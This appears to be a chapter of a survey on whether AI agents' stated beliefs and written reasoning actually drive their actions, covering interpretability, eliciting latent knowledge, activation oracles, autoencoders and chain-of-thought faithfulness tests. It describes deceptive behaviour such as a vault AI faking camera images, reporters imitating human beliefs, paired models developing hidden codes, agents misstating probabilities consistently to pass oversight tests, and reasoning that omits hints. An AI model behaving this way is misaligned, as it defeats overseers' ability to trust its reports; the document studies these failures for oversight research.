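Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they can prepare for later ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model finished the second line with "rabbit". The researchers used a separately trained tool to break the model's activations into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit".

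When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the inserted word, often changing the earlier words to fit. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of change had no effect when made at any other token, so it did not simply make the new word more likely everywhere. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

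*What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. These findings all concern the words a model will write. A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" need not predict anything about the world, such as how a reader will respond.

### The problem of an honest reporter

An overseer who knows that a network contains the forecast that drove its action still needs that forecast translated into a statement people can understand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it may be difficult to train a network to do this honestly.

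Their example is the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a video of the room and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predictor predicts both the theft and the picture, it will correctly output a video in which the diamond looks safe, and only its activations will contain the information that the diamond is gone.

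The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on scenes where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the predictor's activations and reports it. A *human simulator* extracts only the predicted video and predicts what a person who watched it would believe.

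Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The predictor's activations contain the answer.
2. People provide the training answers, and only for scenes that they understand correctly.
3. In those scenes, the truth and what a person would believe are the same.
4. Training judges the reporter only by how well it matches those answers.

Both reporters therefore get a perfect score in training, so the score cannot show which one training has produced. Their answers will differ when a theft is too clever for people to notice. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. But if people make mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator has an advantage, because it reproduces the mistakes.

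The same thing could happen with the delivery robot. Suppose a dispatcher looks at 1,000 camera images that show the whole of corridor B and correctly judges whether the robot would be late. Both kinds of reporter would learn to give the same answers. Now suppose a cart is behind a fire door, where the camera can't see it. The robot's world model has learned from earlier deliveries that carts wait there, so it gives the robot a 0.3 chance of being on time if it takes B. A dispatcher who saw only the image would say 0.9. The direct translator reports the world model's estimate of 0.3, while the human simulator reports 0.9, as the dispatcher would.

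A probe trained on people's answers has the same weakness, since it too may find what a person would believe. Intervening on what the probe finds might not reveal the error. The SmartVault selects actions by how the predicted video looks to people, so changing what a person would conclude from the video can change its choice. The probe would have found a quantity that affects the choice, but that quantity would still be the wrong answer to a question about the diamond.

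### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One way to attack the third premise is to collect scenes in which an observer is mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine one person operating the vault and trying to fool the observer. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the training answers, so a reporter that imitates the observer will answer some questions wrongly.

A more capable imitator could still get them right. Suppose people know of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and the operator exploits the ninth. An ordinary observer may not think of it, but a reporter could check all 100 and match the operator's answer. It would still be predicting what a very careful person would believe. If the SmartVault later exploited a fact about transistors that no person understands, this reporter would report the diamond as safe.

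Another remedy changes the fourth premise by also penalising complicated reporters. This should favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to find particular facts in the predictor.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends on how people think, so it stays roughly the same as the predictor grows, but the translator may have to become more complicated. For example, if the predictor represents the room as a collection of atoms, the translator needs a long set of rules to work out which atoms make up a diamond. At some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

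Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising the reporter's computing time, because a translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make the translator faster than the human simulator. A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* instead rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator distinguishes real safety from a convincing fake and a human simulator doesn't. The counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by varying its answers at random.

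These counterexamples are hypothetical, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. The counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to produce an honest reporter, but not that it would usually fail.

### Models that answer questions about activations

More recent methods train language models to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) take activations from one language model, insert them into the prompt of another, and ask a question about them. They trained the second model, the oracle, on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions that the first model had received, and in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it was given a few activations and had to produce the words just before or after them.

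They tested the oracles on models with known secrets. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internal activity. On three of four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method.

Training scored the oracle's predictions of the next words against the words that really came next in the text, not against the first model's own forecast. An oracle could therefore do well by making its own accurate prediction, just as a probe trained on real arrival times could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a related problem in evaluation: an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer the question from that. Among other changes, it recommends training on text that the first model wrote itself,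 so that the next words are at least that model's own.

### Descriptions tested by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders do not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbalizer turns a list of activations h into a short description z, and a reconstructor turns the description back into activations. Training reduces the average squared error

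‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information should make the error larger. In Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one of several checks on the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. They could not observe this belief directly, so they changed things that should affect it. Making test questions more realistic tended to reduce mentions of testing in the descriptions, and pushing the activations towards "this is a test" increased them. This happened even when the model's output almost never mentioned testing. The descriptions thus tracked changes in the belief, but how often they mention testing does not measure its strength. If 20% of descriptions mention testing, that does not necessarily mean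 the model assigned a 20% probability to being in a test.

The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model had read, though claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to confirm a forecast of 0.3, since a description is likely to get details such as exact numbers wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased in other models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's alternative method, which models the range of activations that could fit a description, limited this increase.

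A false description can still allow good reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the corridor is clear" whenever the activations represent a blocked corridor, and the reconstructor learns to reverse the meaning. Reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs of models consistently developed private codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own models, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But this test mainly detects codes that depend on exact wording. In the corridor example, the reconstructor could still reverse the meaning of the false description after it was translated.

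Early in training, the verbalizer also resembles the human simulator, because it learns from an observer's guesses. Another Claude model reads the text and summarizes what it guesses a language model would be thinking about at that point, and the verbalizer learns to copy these summaries before it learns from reconstruction. Training on reconstruction then ties its descriptions more closely to the activations, but does not directly reward a true statement over a plausible one.

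### How close these methods come to testing a forecast

Natural language autoencoders can reveal information that a model does not report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge things like the historical period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

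The method did less well at showing what had influenced an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed. A second model then read a description of the activations and judged whether the mark had misled the first. Scores on this test did not rise with training beyond an early stage, or with improvements to the autoencoder that raised scores on most of their other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an overseer will usually have to change something to find out whether the model used a piece of information, because a better description of the activations won't contain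 the answer.

A description can help the overseer make that change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's real activations. In the carrot couplet, they replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description. Claude Opus 4.6 then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

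Another of their experiments comes closer to a forecast of consequences. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and made the corresponding change to the activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably worked by changing how the model represented the result of each choice.

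This shows use, but in a narrow case, since the model had read about the reward in its instructions and did not have to predict it from a world model. Its behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Replacing a reward with a penalty also does more than remove the advantage of even numbers, just as promising that B will always be punctual does more than make it as punctual as A. An experiment closer to the guaranteed-outcome test would give odd and even numbers the same reward and add a small charge for even ones.

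None of these evaluations compared a description with a forecast the researchers already knew the model held. A test with the delivery robot could start with a world model whose figure for B researchers can read directly, such as 0.3, and check whether the description gives the same figure. Researchers could then change the figure in the description to 0.9, make the corresponding change to the activations, and see whether the world model's figure and the robot's route both change.

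## Testing stated probabilities against choices

Most overseers of a language model can only send it prompts and read its answers, without access to its activations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such an overseer can learn by asking an agent for a probability, asking it separately for a decision, and comparing the two over many cases. The overseer doesn't need to know the agent's goals. For example, the method works whether a robot that avoids a route gives a lot of weight to punctuality or hardly any.

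### What a stated probability should contain

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model. On 200 mornings, it states a 0.3 chance that corridor B is clear. It takes route B on 100 of those mornings and route A on the other 100. A camera in the corridor shows that B was clear on 50 of the mornings the robot took B, but only 10 of the mornings it took A.

The stated probability of 0.3 is accurate on average, since B was clear on 60 of the 200 mornings, but it can't be the whole belief behind the robot's choices. Someone who hears only "0.3" can't tell good mornings from bad ones. If they also see which way the robot turns, they can put the chance that B is clear at 50% or 10%, depending on the turn. So something in the robot distinguished the mornings in a way that its stated probability didn't reflect.

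Yamin and colleagues call a belief sufficient if this doesn't happen. Once an observer knows the stated probability *p*, the action *a* should give no further information about the state of the world θ, which here is whether B is clear:

a ⊥ θ | p.

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given". An overseer can measure the size of a failure by comparing how well *p* predicts the state on its own and when combined with the action. In the example, predicting 0.3 every morning gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Predicting 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the robot's choice, gives 0.17, which is 19% lower.

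A robot that states random probabilities and picks its route at random would also pass this test, because its choices reveal nothing. Yamin and colleagues therefore add monotonicity, which means that as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the state is true. With two routes, the robot should take B at least as often when it states 0.6 as when it states 0.3.

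With three or more actions, the share of a single action can rise and then fall. A doctor may postpone a diagnosis most often when the probability is middling. The general condition is that the sum

Σ q_a(p) · d_a

never falls as *p* rises. Here q_a(p) is how often the agent takes action *a* when it states *p*, and d_a is how much more that action is worth to it if the state is true than if it is false. The overseer doesn't know the values of d_a, so the test searches for any set of them, not all equal, that satisfies the condition. The agent fails only if no such set exists.

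### The near-rational agent

An agent that always maximised expected utility would switch from one action to another at a sharp threshold. Language models choose partly at random, so Yamin and colleagues use a looser model of rationality. Their near-rational agent chooses a probability q_a for each action so as to maximise

Σ q_a · EU_a(p) − C(q),

where EU_a(p) is the action's expected utility under the agent's belief, and C is a cost that depends only on the mixture of actions. One choice of C gives an agent that usually takes the best action but makes more mistakes when the options are close. Another penalises departures from a default policy. That version covers a robot with a fixed habit of taking route A, which a good enough forecast for B can overcome.

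Sufficiency follows because the agent's input affects its choice only through its belief. Two mornings that give the robot the same belief also give it the same probability of taking B, so its choice gives no information about the corridor beyond what the belief gives. The argument does not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, and Yamin and colleagues show that it also covers agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as people do.

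The model has one restriction on utility, which can depend on the action and the state of the world but not on the input. Otherwise, someone could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent likes to act that way when it receives that input, and the explanation would not need to mention beliefs.

This restriction determines how the test treats the floor-marking robot. Suppose red markings tend to appear on days when B is blocked. A robot that avoids red will make choices that predict blockages, and if its stated probability ignores the markings, it will fail sufficiency. An outside observer can't tell whether the robot believes that red means "blocked" or just avoids red. Yamin and colleagues count whatever in its choices predicts the state as part of its belief. If the markings are unrelated to blockages, the robot's avoidance of red looks like random variation, and the robot can pass.

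Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If an agent's data satisfy both conditions, then some near-rational agent that really holds the stated probabilities would produce the same combination of statements, actions and outcomes. (The proof allows a slightly wider class of costs C.) An overseer who knows nothing about the agent's utilities therefore cannot use the same data to show that a passing agent doesn't hold its stated probabilities. They describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the agent's statement than to proving it.

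### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models of childhood fever and infant colic built by a pediatrician. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025.

Each task had 200 cases, and every model was given each case five times. In one conversation, the model read a description of the patient and gave a probability. In a separate conversation, it read the same description and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not fit its decision to a probability it had just given.

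All 16 pairs of model and task failed sufficiency, by widely varying amounts. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 30% for Llama on diabetes and 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease, but made almost no difference for the other three model settings on diabetes. The improvement was statistically clear in only eight of the 16 pairs. The average reduction across tasks was 15% for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

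The models did better on monotonicity. In nine pairs, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction at every step. In six more, the data were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way, but did not establish a shift at every step. Llama on fever was the only pair that violated the condition, and the violation was small.

An overseer needs both tests because a choice can follow a stated belief closely and still depend on something else. Of all 16 pairs, Llama on colic had the strongest monotonic relationship between stated probability and choice, but its actions also contained the most information missing from its statements.

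Yamin and colleagues replaced each stated probability with one fitted to the observed frequencies, but all 16 pairs still failed, most by more than before. The corridor example suggests why this correction did not help. All 200 mornings have the same stated probability, so any correction gives them all the same new number and cannot separate the good mornings from the bad.

Some of the measured failure may come from variation between runs rather than from a model leaving information out of its stated probability. The same model gave different probabilities when asked the same question again, with a typical spread of about 0.10. If one run arrives at 0.3 for a patient and another at 0.5, the second run's decision can reveal information that the first run's statement lacks, even though each run would have acted on its own belief.

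Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, the probability that a patient has diabetes should equal the average of the probabilities for patients with and without high blood pressure, weighted by how likely each is. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who argue that accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use in decisions are separate standards for attributing a belief. An overseer checking an agent's explanation mainly needs evidence that the agent used the stated belief in its decision.

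### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each of a model's answers as a noisy measurement of an underlying belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had produced the higher average result. Three of the questions asked for a likelihood, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

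Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with a single hidden number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies around *z*, and the probability P of answering "yes" to a decision is given by

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β · log[z / (1 − z)].

Each decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated α and β on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

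These predictions would fail if a model's answers had little to do with one another. For the most capable models, they put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, so one degree of belief captured about as much as this kind of statistical model could. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure its belief.

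The decisions included equivalent problems in three forms. In one, the model had to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. In another, it had to decide whether to screen, given that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test. In the third, it could accept or decline a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected score would switch to screening or betting at a probability of one third in all three. Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the form, and often required a higher probability to accept the bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which Smolin and Wilder plot the switching points.

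They do not call the framing effects irrational, since caution about bets could be a preference. They think the weaker models hold degrees of belief, but not necessarily as probabilities. An overseer should therefore hesitate to call a weak model insincere for stating a probability of 0.4 but declining a bet that pays 2 to 1. The stated number may still rise and fall with the belief that guides the model's decisions.

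Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test with their estimate of *z* in place of the stated probability. For the most capable models, the decisions carried little extra information about the true outcome, on average less than 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This test is easier to pass because the estimate drew on all 16 answers, including the decision being tested. The result fits the idea that much of the earlier failure came from variation between single answers, which pooling reduces. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this.

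In another of their experiments, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded it. A fresh conversation may therefore produce a different belief, so an overseer who wants to know the belief behind a particular action should copy the agent's conversation from just before the action and ask for the probability there.

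### Agents that act against their own calculations

Sometimes an agent's text openly contradicts its choice. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, a set of buttons with unknown average rewards and let it press one at a time for 50 turns. They told it to score the buttons by the upper confidence bound, a standard rule that takes a button's average reward so far and adds a larger bonus the less often the button has been pressed. The model then had to act on its scores.

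The model worked out the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. If it had then said "I pressed it because it had the highest score", anyone who read the calculation could have seen that this was false. The researchers supplied the scoring rule, though, so the result shows that the model failed to follow a calculation and isn't direct evidence about its own forecasts. Schmied and colleagues found that further training with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the model's calculations and its choices.

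*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures the size of such a disagreement. In this October 2026 study, researchers had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move around a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its own position, the key and the door. They used the moves it chose to infer how much it valued each situation.

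From these estimates, they calculated the agent's regret, which is how much value it could expect to lose by its move compared with choosing after learning its true situation. Regret Δ has two parts:

Δ = R + I.

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best move under its own belief. I is the further value it would gain by learning its true situation before choosing, so only R counts as a failure to act on the belief. In the researchers' made-up example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up, the best move under its belief, would have been worth 3.95, and learning its position first would have raised the expected value to 5.34. R is therefore 1.48 and I is 1.39, for a total regret of 2.87.

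Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning brought its moves closer to its estimated belief. However, the measure I rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the belief that the probes recovered became less precise.

These figures warrant caution for two reasons. First, the values that define the gap are estimated from the model's own choices, separately before and after reasoning. The estimates correctly predicted 29% of moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Estimates that fit the choices better also tend to make the gap look smaller. Second, the model could see the whole grid, so the uncertainty may be in the probes rather than the model. In 15 situations, the researchers compared the probes with asking the model directly whether a neighbouring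 square was blocked. The model always answered correctly, while the probes made mistakes.

In the three clearest cases, which do not depend on these estimates, the model chose a move towards a blocked square and so stayed where it was. When the researchers asked it separately about the same situation, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

To track how choices formed during reasoning, the researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning text and made it choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model explicitly settled on a move in the text, and in all but one of these its preference had stabilised earlier, usually by more than 500 tokens. A forecast that first appears near the end of the text probably came too late to produce the choice, unless the model had already used it without writing it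 down. Changes of mind also had little to do with corrected beliefs. The preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the model's answers about its surroundings changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

To see what could change a choice, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the grid. Adding one sentence that said the model's second choice was the correct move also usually switched its preference. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, this sentence switched the preference in 62.5% of cases, compared with about 10% for a neutral sentence.

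Changing the activations had much less effect than editing the text. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 21% of cases. These edits covered only certain layers and directions, so a different edit might work better. The text edits also don't show that written forecasts drive the model's choices, because the added sentence recommended a move instead of changing the model's forecast of what that move would lead to.

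### Misreports that pass

An agent can misstate its beliefs and pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, as long as it misstates them consistently. Suppose the robot divides every probability by three before stating it, so that 0.9 becomes 0.3. Different beliefs produce different numbers, so its statements contain all the information in its beliefs, and sufficiency holds. Higher beliefs produce higher numbers, so monotonicity holds too. If the robot takes B whenever it believes the chance of a clear corridor is at least 0.6, its statements and choices look the same as those of an honest robot that takes B whenever it believes the chance is at least 0.2.

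Even a robot that reverses its beliefs, stating 0.1 when it believes 0.9, would pass this test. The overseer has assumed nothing about what the robot wants, so the data also fit an honest robot that prefers corridor B when that corridor is blocked. A log of real outcomes would show that the stated probabilities are inaccurate, but an honest robot's probabilities can also be inaccurate.

To catch such misreports, the overseer needs to know the payoffs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty of λ points for a wrong one and nothing for declining to answer. With confidence *c*, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so it is worthwhile only if

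c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A model should answer only if it is at least about 91% confident when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, and 99% confident when the penalty is 100. Yet neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. With penalties of 10 or more, its choices matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

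A model in this experiment could always answer and still satisfy sufficiency and weak monotonicity, because a constant choice carries no information and never moves in the wrong direction. The known payoffs expose the mismatch but do not explain it. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's real confidence may fit its decisions better than its stated probability does, and that points existing only in a prompt may give it no incentive. Most of the models were small ones from 2025, but the close agreement between GPT-5.6 Terra's choices and its instructed thresholds suggests that known payoffs are more informative with stronger models.

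An overseer could use this method on the robot that divides by three. Suppose the robot can hand its parcel to a courier for a guaranteed 0.5 points, or try corridor B and score 1 point if it is clear. A robot that states 0.3 and believes it should use the courier, while one that states 0.3 but believes 0.9 should try the corridor. The overseer can find the probability on which the robot acts by varying the points for using the courier. A robot determined to deceive could still use the courier every time and accept the lost points, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests would not expose a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

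### Testing what each action would cause

Most of the beliefs in these experiments are about things the agent's decision cannot change. A patient has kidney disease whether or not the model recommends a test, and corridor B is clear or blocked before the robot moves. But "B would have made me late" is a forecast about the effect of an action. The sufficiency test does not apply to it directly, because the robot's route affects whether the parcel arrives on time, so the two will be correlated even if the robot reports its beliefs honestly and completely.

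The overseer must first ask for a separate forecast for each route, including the one the robot will reject. The grid-world researchers asked questions of this kind, such as whether each possible move would hit a wall and where the agent would end up. But they excluded the answers when calculating the belief-action gap, because a model may respond to a question by working out an answer it had not used in its decision.

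Sufficiency then has to be redefined to mean that, given the robot's forecasts for both routes, knowing its choice as well should not help predict how B would turn out if the robot were sent that way. Nobody sees how B would have turned out on the mornings when the robot takes A. To get round this, the overseer can record the robot's choice every morning and then, on a random half of the mornings, send the robot down B whatever it chose. The robot's choice still decides its route on the other mornings, so it has a reason to choose well.

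Suppose that on each of 200 mornings the robot forecasts a 0.8 chance of being on time by A and 0.3 by B, and that on 100 of them the overseer sends it by B whatever it chose. The robot had chosen A on 80 of those 100 mornings, and it arrives on time on 20 of the 80. It had chosen B on the other 20, and it arrives on time on 10 of them. Its forecast for B is right on average, since it is on time on 30 of the 100 mornings. But B succeeds 25% of the time when the robot had chosen A and 50% when it had chosen B, so the robot's choice again reflects something that its forecast leaves out.

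To test monotonicity, the overseer should compare mornings with the same forecast for A and check whether the robot chooses B more often as its forecast for B rises. Otherwise, a busy day throughout the building, which lowers both forecasts, could hide the effect of either forecast.

Even these comparisons would not prove that the forecast causes the choice. A red marking might lower the robot's stated forecast for B and separately make it turn away. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gives an example of two explanations that only an intervention could separate. When 12 frontier models were asked questions with unknowable answers, they were more willing to commit to an answer if the prompt included a panel of technical indicators. The panel might have informed them or only looked authoritative. With an entirely invented panel, they committed in 36.8% of cases, about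 as often as with real indicators and well above the 24.5% without any panel, so the effect did not depend on the indicators being true.

With the robot, the overseer has to raise the forecast for B while leaving the red marking in place, for instance by telling the robot that someone has just moved the carts. If the stated forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot should choose B about as often as it does on ordinary mornings when its forecast is 0.7. If it still avoids B as often as before, the result is as ambiguous as a failure to switch in the guaranteed-outcome test.

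## Changing the written reasoning to see whether the action changes

Telling the delivery robot that someone has moved the carts changes its information about the building as well as its forecast. If the robot runs on a language model that reasons in writing before it acts, an overseer can edit only the forecast in that writing. For example, if the robot has written "Route B will be late" and is about to take route A, the overseer can change the sentence to say that route B will be on time and see which route the robot takes.

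### Two causal pictures

In one picture, the written reasoning lies between the situation and the action:

situation → reasoning → action

In the other, the situation produces both of them separately:

reasoning ← situation → action

An overseer who only reads the text can't tell these two pictures apart, because in both the agent writes a sentence about lateness and then turns towards A. Changing the sentence should affect the action only in the first picture. Real models can combine the two. A choice can also come before the text that justifies it, as in the grid world described earlier, where the model's preferred move usually settled well before the model named a move in its reasoning.

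The robot's explanation can still be true if the written forecast doesn't affect its action. The robot's activations may contain a forecast that B will be late, and that forecast may produce both the turn and the sentence. Changing the sentence would then have no effect, although the robot did take A because it expected B to be late. The test can therefore show only whether the *written* forecast affects the action. If it doesn't, the overseer still has to look for a forecast in the activations.

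### The test step by step

1. Save everything the robot had read and written before it chose a route.
2. Find the sentence that states the forecast, here "Route B will be late."
3. Make two edited copies. In one, reverse the forecast: "Route B will be on time." In the other, reword it harmlessly: "Taking route B would mean arriving after noon."
4. Delete the reasoning that followed the sentence, and let the model continue from each copy many times until it chooses a route.
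5. Compare how often the robot takes route A from each copy.

Suppose the robot takes A in 90 of 100 runs from the reworded copy and in 35 of 100 from the reversed one. The reversal lowers the rate by 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, far more than chance would produce. The reworded copy is the baseline because interrupting and restarting the reasoning may itself change some choices. If the rates were 0.90 and 0.87, the reversal would have had little or no effect.

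As in the guaranteed-outcome test, B should be only as punctual as A in the new forecast, and A should carry a small charge to break the tie.

The result also depends on whether the model is allowed to write more before it chooses. If it has to choose at once, the test measures its response to the edited sentence alone. If it can keep writing, it behaves more as it normally would, but it may also notice the edit and correct it.

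### Biased answers and unmentioned hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to language models' prompts that favoured one answer, such as example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models shifted towards the favoured answer and wrote plausible reasoning for it that did not mention these features. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler. On many tasks, the models' answers often stayed the same.

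Anthropic's researchers used the first method again in 2025, with models trained to reason at length. They put a hint about the answer in the prompt and, when the hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was incomplete, but it may still have affected the answer, because a hint can change the answer by changing what the model writes.

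Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Thought Branches* that hints work in this way. They took 40 questions on which a hint had pushed a DeepSeek model towards a wrong answer. For each, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also reduced the model's use of "Wait", a word that often comes before a change of mind, by 30%.

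Similarly, a red marking might make the robot list every possible delay on route B and none on route A. Its written reasoning would then affect its choice without revealing why the reasoning was one-sided.

### Reversing steps and measuring the effect

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, automated the editing. A second model rewrites one step of an agent's reasoning so that it contradicts the original, and the agent continues from there to a new answer. The score is

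φ = 1 − S(a, a\*),

where S is the similarity between the original answer *a* and the new answer *a*\*, from 0 to 1. If the answers are nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, Khanzadeh counts a violation of faithfulness. For an agent based on GPT-4o, with the first step reversed, the violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning about facts has little effect on the answers. In one example, however, the edit forced the agent to start from the premise that humans are not warming the climate, and the agent still gave essentially its original answer. A model that knows the premise is false should do that whether or not it normally relies on its reasoning. The study also didn't compare these edits with harmless rewording, and the number of runs is unclear, since the paper describes 500 questions but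 discusses results from 30 pieces of reasoning. The contrast between facts and mathematics is more informative than any of the three rates. A model can recall a fact without the written steps, but it may need them to calculate.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how the effect depends on a step's position. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and recorded the change in the model's confidence. Confidence here is the margin

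m = (score of the best correct token − score of the best other token) / σ,

where σ is the typical spread of the model's scores, which makes different models comparable. The effect of corrupting the step is

100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|.

If such an edit lowers the robot's margin for route A from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If the edit raises the margin from 4 to 6, the effect is −50, which means the robot was more confident without the original step.

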